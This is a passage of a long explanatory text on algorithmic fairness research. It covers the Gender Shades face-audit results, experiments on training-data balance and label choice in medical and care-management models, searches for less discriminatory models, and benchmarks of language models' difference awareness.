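- The strict judge releases 60 people, of whom 6 reoffend.

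The lenient judge released 30 more people and 12 more reoffended, so about 40% of those extra people reoffended. This estimate is valid only if the court assigns cases at random and the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. It also doesn't cover the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

People find it hard to match remedies to the causes of unfairness. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise with 37 students on a graduate course, all of whom had taken a machine learning class. After a 45-minute lecture on how each stage of development can cause harm, teams picked a real use of AI and had half an hour to suggest causes and remedies. One team blamed a child welfare tool's harm to Black communities on the fact that it recorded race only as white, Black or other. This is an unlikely cause,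 since Black families had their own category. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed more comprehensive data collection, without being specific about either. A professional team would have more time and could inspect the data, but the researchers say they have seen similar difficulties among practitioners.

### Gender Shades and what the vendors changed

The best-known evidence of unequal accuracy comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of commercial software that labelled photographed faces as male or female. The audit tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which made Face++.

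Existing test sets were unsuitable because about 80% of the people in one, and 86% in another, had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. These were the error rates in 2017:

| | All | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
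|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the first column would not have known about the differences in the others. Separate figures for sex and skin type would also have hidden part of the problem. Face++ made errors on 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but almost all of those errors were on women.

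The photographs from the African parliaments varied more in quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the other South African members.

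This made picture quality an unlikely explanation, but the audit could not show that unbalanced training data was the cause, because the vendors did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour itself might not be fully responsible, since darker skin could be correlated with face shapes or forms of gender presentation that were rare in the training data.

All three vendors released new versions within seven months of the audit's publication. By a second audit in August 2018, their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women, respectively, and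 none of the lighter-skinned men.

IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of diverse training data when they announced their updates. That fits the theory that too few cases caused the gap, but the updates weren't a controlled test. The vendors may also have changed their models and training methods, or tuned their products for this particular kind of photograph.

Face recognition was still unfair in other tasks after systems improved at labelling faces as male or female. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces.

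Microsoft later withdrew the gender detection feature that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. In June 2022 it stopped offering gender and age detection to new customers and gave existing customers a year to stop using them, saying that such features could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Better training data could reduce the product's errors without resolving whether strangers should use software to guess people's gender at all.

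Collecting more faces can also wrong the people in the pictures. After the audit, IBM built a more varied dataset, Diversity in Faces, from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use. The people pictured in Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in 2025, gave informed consent and were paid. It contains about 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from some 80 countries and areas. FHIBE is mainly for testing, so it can help developers find a gap like the one Gender Shades found, but they will need other data to close it.

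### Changing the balance of men and women

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) describes a controlled experiment that used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients of the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers trained models to recognise 14 conditions, including pneumonia and collapsed lung.

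Larrazabal and colleagues made training sets of equal size in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women. The men's and women's images included equal numbers of cases of each disease, so a model could not do worse on women simply because it was trained on fewer sick women. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections and tested every model on men and women separately.

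Models trained on images of only one sex did worse on the other. Even when one sex made up a quarter of the training images, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. The balanced models did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex, so replacing half of the men's images with women's did not detectably reduce performance on men.

The pattern held for two other model designs and a second collection of 224,316 X-rays. Because only the balance of the sexes changed, the experiment is strong evidence that the imbalance caused the pattern. It is weaker evidence of how large the problem is in ordinary use, because women supplied 43.5% of the images in the original collection, a much milder imbalance than 25%.

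### When more cases help and when better inputs are needed

Balance is not always the answer. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's average error for a group into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

- Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible model, because the inputs do not contain enough information. The repair is to measure something new.
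- Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error from a model too simple to fit the group. A more flexible model may reduce it.
- Variance is the error that comes from having learned from one limited sample instead of another. More cases reduce it.

The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

If the noise differs between groups, even the best possible model for those inputs will have unequal error rates. Developers can equalise the rates only by making predictions worse for some people or by finding more informative inputs. Chen and colleagues argue that making predictions worse is hard to defend in medicine, where it can harm patients.

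To estimate how much more data would help, they train a model on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to its error:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here *n* is the number of cases, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5 for two groups, but δ is 10% for group A and 15% for group B. With 10,000 cases from A and 400 from B, the error rates are 11% and 20%. Raising B to 10,000 cases lowers its rate to 16%. The gap shrinks from nine points to five, and more data of the same kind cannot eliminate it.

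Chen and colleagues applied the method to three prediction tasks. In the first, a model used 32,561 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. But from the fitted curves, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates.

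They then looked for subgroups in which men's and women's false negative rates differed most. Among managers and executives who earned more than $50,000, the model missed 41% of the women and 16% of the men. In other occupations the rates were much closer, at 54% and 46%. One possible reason is that "manager" covers a wide range of jobs and the recorded details explain men's pay in those jobs better than women's. If so, a more detailed job category would help more than extra records.

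The second task was to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using notes on 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital. The model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the dataset, while White patients made up 71%. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, of 10.3% and 10.9%, but very different error rates. The number of people from a group in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the predictions for that group will be. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests that a hospital might first look for better information about these patients.

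For the third, predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, the error was larger for women authors than for men. Here the curves suggested that adding reviews of books by the less represented sex could remove the gap entirely.

These estimates depend on extending a curve well beyond the data, and noise is hard to measure when a model has many inputs. But a team can run the test before paying for new records, and a curve that has already flattened is a good reason to spend the money on something else.

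### Repairs that fail in a new hospital

A fairness correction that works on one hospital's patients may not work on another's. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on collections from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States. They compared patients by age, race, sex, and sex and race combined, across four diagnostic tasks.

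Shortcuts are patterns that help a model predict the label but have no medical basis. A model can tell a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray with surprising accuracy. If a disease is more common among older patients in the training data, the model may use signs of age in place of signs of disease, and miss the disease in younger patients. In this study, models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in missed diagnoses, and the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

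Yang and colleagues tried several repairs. Some gave more weight to groups that were rare or badly served, and others trained the model to discard information about group membership. On other patients from the Boston collection, several repairs greatly reduced the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy. For example, the share of enlarged hearts that standard models missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, and the best repairs closed this gap. However, some of the fairer models had worse calibration, as expected from the impossibility theorems.

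The improvements often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group, and asked whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest elsewhere:

- In five combinations the correlation was negative, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.
- In three it was positive but weak.
- In the other eight it was stronger. For fluid around the lungs, compared by age, it was almost perfect, at 0.98.

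Accuracy transferred much more reliably, so a model that a hospital bought could be as accurate as promised but no longer fair. Patients and diagnoses differ greatly between hospitals. About 40% of the Boston images had the label "no finding", compared with 10% in a collection from Stanford, California. A correction fitted to the differences between groups in Boston may be wrong for Stanford.

The models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest in new places, so buyers can look for models with this trait. But a hospital still needs to test the model on its own patients, because fairness figures from the vendor's test data are not enough. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, gives similar advice about accuracy, after finding that some models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients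 they correctly identify as healthy) on outside data.

### Bias inherited from a pretrained model

Many organisations now take a language model that another company has pretrained on a huge collection of text and adapt it to their own task. One way to do this is fine-tuning, or training the model further on a smaller set of examples. If the original model associates surgeons with men, an employer might hope that correcting this association before fine-tuning would make the finished system fairer.

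*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested this with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. In one task, the model had to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. In another, it had to detect abusive comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues added random noise to the model, applied an algorithm that removes gender associations, or replaced the model with one that had not been pretrained.

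These changes had little effect on the occupation gaps after fine-tuning. The algorithm reduced the associations between pronouns and occupations as intended, but the finished model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. For the Wikipedia comments, noise or a lack of pretraining reduced the typical bias slightly, but not the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay".

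The fine-tuning data seemed a better explanation. The model recognised women more reliably in occupations where a larger share of the biographies were about women, and that share accounted for most of the differences between occupations. But when Steed and colleagues balanced the number of men's and women's biographies within each occupation, the gaps between men and women hardly changed. They point out that balancing the numbers doesn't change the wording of the biographies, so the model can still learn from differences in how people describe, for example, male and female surgeons.

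In contrast, *Overcoming Bias in Pretrained Models by Manipulating the Finetuning Dataset* (2023) reports that models can inherit bias from pretraining, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it, often with little loss of performance. The differing results suggest that the effect of rebalancing depends on the task and on which feature of the data causes the bias.

Many organisations no longer fine-tune a model and instead give it written instructions. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* (2024) contrasts its findings on newer models, including Mistral, with the fine-tuning results. This contrast makes sense because instructions leave the model's internal settings unchanged, so no later training overwrites what it learned. An employer that relies on instructions therefore has more reason to care about the original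 data, which it usually cannot inspect.

### Representative records of an unjust past

A model trained on a balanced dataset can still discriminate. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group are good at the job. Managers rated all 500 able men as good, but only 400 of the 500 able women, and no one else. A model that predicts these ratings perfectly will recommend 500 men and 400 women. It satisfies equalised odds when measured against the ratings, because it makes no errors for either sex. Its impact ratio of 0.80 also passes the four-fifths rule. Yet it rejects one in five able women and no able men.

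The experiments on data composition would not detect labels that are wrong more often for one group, because they compare predictions with labels from the same source as the training labels. Larrazabal and colleagues' labels came from an automatic reading of radiologists' reports. If the radiologists had overlooked a disease more often in women, the training and test data would have contained the same mistake, and a model trained on balanced data could have appeared to perform equally well for both sexes. To detect such errors, researchers need an independent measurement, such as a more reliable medical test or a work test that managers do not mark.

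Sometimes accurate labels describe an unjust world. In the census data that Chen and colleagues used, 26% of men outside managerial jobs earned more than $50,000, compared with 9% of women. Those figures may be correct, but an employer that used a model of past earnings to set salaries would carry any unfairness in past pay into its new offers. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the difference more precise. To avoid repeating any past unfairness, the employer would have to predict something other than past pay or set salaries some other way.

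## Experiments that change the target, the inputs and the model

Deciding what a model should predict is part of problem formulation, the work of turning an organisation's goal into a task a computer can perform. Researchers can test these choices much as they test data. They keep the records fixed, change one part of the design and compare who is selected.

### From a goal to a decision

Suppose a job centre has 100 places on a coaching scheme and wants to offer them to the people who most need help finding work. Its team has to make five choices, and each can change who gets a place.

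1. **Target variable.** The team could predict how long people will be out of work or how much they will cost in benefits. A woman whose partner earns a good wage may receive little benefit however long she is unemployed, so a model that predicts cost would put her near the bottom.
2. **Label.** The centre's records show when people stopped claiming, which isn't always when they found a job. A man who stopped claiming to look after his father counts as a quick success, and the model learns that people like him need no help.
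3. **Inputs.** If the records leave out childcare, a single parent and a childless person with the same work history get the same score.
4. **Loss function.** This is the formula for how bad each error is, and training makes the total as small as possible. Suppose nine in ten warehouse workers find a job in 2 months and the tenth takes 42, while every shop worker takes 5. A model that minimises squared errors predicts the average, which is 6 months for warehouse workers and 5 for shop workers, so warehouse workers go first. A model that minimises absolute errors predicts the median, which is 2 months and 5, so shop workers go first.
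5. **Threshold.** Suppose women hold 20 of the top 100 positions on the list and 60 of the next 100. Doubling the number of places would raise their share from 20% to 40%.

None of these choices is obviously unreasonable, and a team could make all five without anyone mentioning fairness. The students in the classroom exercise by Black and colleagues found even the first choice hard. Some members of a team working on organ transplants described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would. A model that predicts who would receive an organ copies the hospitals' past choices, good or bad. Black and colleagues also surveyed the research on fairness and found that most of it concerns the statistical model, with much less on how teams formulate the problem.

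### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. Unusually for outside researchers, they had access to its inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' medical records.

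"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for its care management programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than White patients with the same score.

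Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a list without the health gap to see how the gap affected places on the programme. They took the White patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

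The tool did not use race. Its target was each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether the scores were calibrated for cost would have found little wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so accurate predictions of their costs underestimated their illness. Everyone in the study had insurance, and Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the lower spending, such as trouble with transport or time off work, discrimination by doctors, and mistrust of the health system.

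Next they trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. None of them used race as an input. "Avoidable costs" are costs from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
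| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether the change made it less accurate depends on which patients the hospital wanted to find.

The retrained models are a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the swapping exercise. The swaps used each patient's actual health, which a model that predicts a year ahead doesn't have. That helps explain why the exercise produced a Black share of 46.5%, while the best new label produced only 26.7%.

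The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to replace the label with an index combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

The hospital's doctors raised the share of Black patients in the programme only slightly. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

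### Problems with the replacement label

Recorded chronic conditions are also a proxy, because a condition is recorded only if it is diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) explains that patients from racial minorities who have diabetes are less likely to be diagnosed, partly because they have less access to care. A model trained on diagnoses will therefore underestimate their risk, even if it is perfectly calibrated to the recorded diagnoses. If Black patients at the hospital were also underdiagnosed, even the label that gave the fairest result in Obermeyer's experiment understated their needs.

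Even a good measure of illness may not identify the patients whom the programme would help most. A patient with five well-controlled conditions may gain less from a nurse's visits than one with two that are getting worse, but the hospital assumed that the sickest would benefit most. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases in which a model's target leaves out things that the decision-makers care about.

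When no better label exists, a team can still work out how much the flaws in the current one matter. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) recommends sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the fairness measures under different assumed amounts of bias in the label. An employer that trains a model on performance reviews could calculate how far managers would have to underrate women before the model failed its fairness test. If a very slight underrating would be enough, passing the test is weak evidence that the model is fair.

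When the label is bad, adding an input can also make predictions worse, though developers usually assume it can only help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) derives conditions under which leaving out an input gives better predictions of the outcome of interest. In the earlier policing example, two groups reoffended at the same rate but had recorded rates of 40% and 25%. If the groups are equally large and live in different neighbourhoods, a model that uses neighbourhood will predict arrests more accurately but reproduce that false difference. Without that input, both groups get the same average score of 32.5%, and their ranking is closer to the truth.

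### Why deleting race does not remove its influence

Deleting race from a model's inputs does not stop the model from discriminating by race. The care-management tool did not use race as an input, yet it still disadvantaged Black patients. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, presents Obermeyer's study alongside two articles by Kusner, Loftus and others that explain why deletion fails. One reason is that other inputs act as proxies. An address often predicts race well, and a person's vocabulary can reveal much about their upbringing or gender.

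Real models have hundreds of inputs, and a single one that stands in for group membership can preserve most of a gap between groups. Suppose a bank approved 60% of past applicants from group A and 40% from group B, two groups of equal size. In group A, 90% live in the north of the city, and in group B, 90% live in the south. A model that uses only the district predicts a 58% chance of approval for applicants in the north and 42% for those in the south. Its average prediction is then about 56% for group A and 44% for group B, so almost two-thirds of the original gap remains even though the model has no record of anyone's group.

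Deleting the substitutes as well soon leaves little to predict with. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a parole model that uses a defendant's number of previous offences, which may reflect years of biased policing. The developers must either discard almost all their data or keep data they know to be distorted. Counterfactual fairness lets developers be more selective. If a visa applicant's nationality affects their religion but not their type of work, a model that uses only type of work would give the same result whatever their religion.

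Keeping the characteristic can help the disadvantaged group. Suppose a clinic's records mention a family history of cancer for nearly every White patient who has one, but for only half of the Black patients who do. A blank entry is then much stronger evidence of low risk for a White patient than for a Black patient. A model that includes race can allow for this, but a model without it has to treat both blanks alike and will underestimate the Black patient's risk. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) cites medical research by Zink and colleagues that found models without race can be worse at correcting for racial disparities.

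Using race as an input has also done harm in some cases. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how doctors disproportionately missed lung disease in Black patients. If a formula sets a lower normal range of lung function for Black patients, a doctor may read a sign of disease as normal. In 2023 a panel of the American Thoracic Society concluded that race and ethnicity should not be used to interpret lung function tests.

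Including race in the cancer model corrects for a known gap in the records, while including it in the lung formula builds a past difference into the definition of "healthy". A developer who cannot tell which of these is happening has good reason to be cautious. Including race also does not repair a bad label. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* notes that risk estimates can be wrong for minority patients even when the model includes group membership. The law also restricts or forbids including race in many uses.

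### Many models with the same accuracy

Training data doesn't determine a single model. A team that retrains with a different random starting point, or a slightly different sample, will usually get a model that is about as accurate but makes different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and 25 of each could do it well. Two models each make ten mistakes, so both are 90% accurate:

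- Model X rejects ten able women. It selects 25 men and 15 women, an impact ratio of 0.60.
- Model Y rejects five able women and five able men. It selects 20 of each, an impact ratio of 1.00.

An employer that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to choose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) draws the optimistic conclusion that if a model has unequal effects, an equally good one with smaller effects will almost always exist. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative, and its existence can decide who wins a US disparate impact case.

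Multiplicity can also disadvantage individuals. Model Y rejects the five able men whom model X would have selected, so they lose their chance because of the employer's choice of model, not their ability. Choosing the model with the better impact ratio at least gives the employer a reason for its choice, though that reason may not satisfy the five men.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

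Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested whether a simple search can find such a model and whether the improvement lasts when the model is applied to new people. They used two standard datasets. Adult, which Chen and colleagues also used, contains census records on income. German Credit contains records of borrowers.

They split each dataset into three parts. On the first, they trained 10,000 versions of each type of model by resampling the data or changing the random seed. They then drew up to 100 of these versions, as a firm might, and picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on the second part. Finally, they measured that model on the third part, which had played no role in training or selection. They repeated the search 2,000 times. Their measure of usefulness, or "utility", is the true positive rate minus a weighted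 false positive rate. These are the average changes, compared with the typical model in the search:

| Dataset and model | Change in selection gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 points | Not significant |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Adult, random forest (resampled data) | −1.0 point | +0.012 |
| Adult, random forest (new seeds) | −0.6 points | +0.013 |
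| German Credit, all models | Not significant | Not significant |

On Adult, the fairness gains held up on new people, and with the random forest the fairer model was also slightly more useful. But the gains were small, and logistic regression became less useful. German Credit is a much smaller dataset and had little disparity to begin with, so a search had less room to improve fairness and less data to work with.

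The search also often missed the fairest model. With random forests, the version that looked fairest on the second part of the data was fairest on the third part only 30% to 37% of the time on Adult, and under 2% of the time on German Credit. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that would have been fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for that.

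Laufer and colleagues also show why good results on existing data can never be enough. A rule could select, by name, every good borrower in a lender's old records, and then select everyone who has applied since. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but no lender could use it. Subtler versions are hard to rule out, because a flexible enough model can memorise its data. They therefore define an alternative by its projected results, so a court should ask whether the model can reasonably be expected to be as accurate, and significantly less unequal, among future applicants. That takes judgement, especially when a claimant offers a complicated model in place of a simple one.

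*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the same uncertainty more formally, with a statistical test of whether an alternative exists that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better on one of these counts. The test accounts for regulators having only a limited sample.

At least one search of a real lending model is well documented. In 2020 the online lender Upstart and the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would investigate Upstart's model. The NAACP was concerned, among other things, that the model used details of applicants' education, such as which college they had attended. Black and colleagues report that the investigators found a legally relevant gap between Black and White applicants' approval rates. The investigators then built models with different combinations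 of inputs and measured the gap for each. One had a smaller gap but was somewhat less accurate, and the law firm argued that the loss was small enough to count as equivalent performance. The search took so long that Upstart had already replaced the original model. Black and colleagues think a search that started from likely causes, including the choice of target, might have been faster.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

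Many researchers have treated a trade-off between fairness and accuracy as inevitable. Laufer and colleagues include a 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and others, on the cost of fairness in algorithmic decisions, among the works that take this view. The argument is that if the scores are right, the best policy is to rank everyone on one list and apply the same cut-off. Any rule that changes who is selected must then replace someone with a higher score with someone with a lower one.

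Suppose the coaching scheme with 100 places has 200 candidates from each of two groups. In group A, 80 people have an 80% chance of benefiting, and in group B, 20 people do. Everyone else has a 40% chance. A single cut-off gives the places to the 100 strongest candidates, and on average 80 of them benefit. Equal selection rates would give 50 places to each group, so thirty strong candidates from A would lose their places to thirty weaker ones from B. On average, only 68 people would then benefit, twelve fewer than with the single cut-off. Some of those who lose their places may be poor or disadvantaged in other ways.

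This argument is weak because it assumes the scores are right. If the thirty extra people from group B had an 80% chance all along, and the records understated it, equal selection would involve no loss. The care-management study is an example, since its fairer model was less accurate when judged by cost but more accurate when judged by illness.

Even with correct labels, the trade-off has to apply only to models that are already very good. Laufer and colleagues proved that, for a fixed population, an equally useful rule with no gap in selection rates exists whenever a model's utility is no higher than

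U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λ × n₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the trait, BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates, with group 1's the higher, and λ is the weight on false positives. Take the lender that flagged half of group A and a fifth of group B as likely to default. Each group had 1,000 people, the base rates were 50% and 20%, and 700 people defaulted in all. With λ set to 1:

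U* = 1 − (1,000/1,300) × 0.3 = 0.77

The lender's model had a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 16%, so its utility, the difference between the two, was 0.54. This was far from the point at which making the model fairer must reduce its utility.

This refutes the claim that accuracy always requires a gap, but the theorem is about rules that could exist, and the best of them depend on knowing who will default. A lender has to work with the inputs it has. The searches on Adult and at Upstart are better evidence of what is achievable. They found some fairer models that were no less accurate and others that were slightly less accurate. A firm that claims a fairer model would lose too much accuracy should be able to show what it tried.

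### When treating groups identically is the mistake

Most fairness tests for language models reward identical treatment. The tester changes "man" to "woman" and marks the model down if the answer changes. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 such tests and found that a model that ignores group differences would score perfectly on 32 of them. Yet sometimes the right answer depends on the group. For example, a synagogue hiring a director may restrict its search to Jews, and the US military draft applies only to men.

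Eight sets of 2,000 questions test whether models treat groups differently only when they should. In each set, half of the questions call for treating the groups differently and half for treating them identically. Four sets concern facts, such as which religious groups have a stronger case for asylum. The other four depend on value judgments, such as whether an employer should make a special effort to recruit Black managers. A reader who rejects those judgments can reasonably ignore the scores on these sets.

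Wang and colleagues measure difference awareness as the share of "different" questions that the model answers correctly. To measure contextual awareness, they divide the number of those correct answers by the sum of that number and the number of "identical" questions in which the model wrongly favoured one group. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 "different" questions correctly and wrongly favours one group in 200 "identical" questions scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, for contextual awareness.

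Among ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o were the fairest by the older tests, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased usually made difference awareness worse. For example, a model would correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be unbiased, it would say that neither sex was.

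The exact scores deserve little weight because they can change greatly with the wording of the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports results for Gemma 2 9B with 22 combinations of prompt wording, and the model's difference awareness on the affirmative action questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.83.

Later work suggests that models often have the relevant knowledge but fall back on equal treatment. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether group membership mattered before answering. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But the models were poor at the first step. GPT-5.6 Luna judged that group mattered in 97% of the affirmative action questions and 11% of those about cultural appropriation,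 when the correct figure was 50% for both. In two of the four sets, giving models the wrong answer to the first step made little difference to their final answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models becoming more likely to distinguish between groups, whether or not the case calls for it.

Training can cause the opposite problem by creating differences where there should be none. In reinforcement learning, a language model learns to write answers that a separate reward model scores highly. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that standard training of this kind improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. This was partly because the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

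Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it shouldn't, they trained the model to give equally good answers to both prompts. To compare the answers fairly, their final method swaps the demographic words and scores both answers under the same prompt. Their methods reduced the unwanted differences without lowering overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers where race or gender was relevant. The result depends on the labels, which an automated process assigned using a policy the team wrote with experts, so anyone who disagrees with that policy would want a differently trained model.

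## Interviews and fieldwork with the people who build the systems

Retraining a model on a different label shows how the choice of label affects people, but not why a team made that choice. For example, researchers used hospital records to find the bias in the care-management tool, but those records don't show whether anyone at the manufacturer had considered a target other than cost. To learn how teams make these choices, researchers have to observe or interview them.

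### How a car-finance company changed its target

One of the most detailed accounts of a team choosing a target comes from Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, and carried out more than 50 interviews there. They describe a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history. It sold these details to car dealers as sales leads. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them, and the meaning of quality changed as the project went on:

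1. Some staff thought quality depended on a person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different approval rules, so the team set out to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each person.
3. This required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. The team decided to use credit scores instead.
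4. CarCorp could not legally get exact scores from credit bureaus without people's consent. It had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads, and hoped to predict the rest.
5. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. Business analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan, so the team reduced the task to predicting whether each person's score was above 500.

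Each step was a reasonable answer to a practical problem, but together they changed who would benefit. Suppose a woman has a score of 480, and one dealer has often financed people like her. The model planned in step 2 would send her details to that dealer, while the one in step 5 would discard them. But the earlier model isn't clearly fairer, because it would learn from dealers' past decisions. If dealers had regularly refused people from a man's ethnic group, it might send his details to nobody, even if his score were 520, whereas the later model would pass them on.

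Passi and Barocas don't say which version is better, because that depends on whether it matters more to give each person a chance of a loan or to avoid repeating dealers' biases. They report that the team made the choice because of missing data, cost and business goals, and never explicitly debated its ethics.

The project failed for technical reasons. Many people had scores between 476 and 525, on both sides of the threshold, and the models could separate them barely better than chance. The team couldn't tell whether commercial credit data would help without buying it, and decided not to buy it. The company halted the project two months later. If the project had succeeded, an auditor would have seen a model that predicted credit scores, with no sign that the team had once planned something different.

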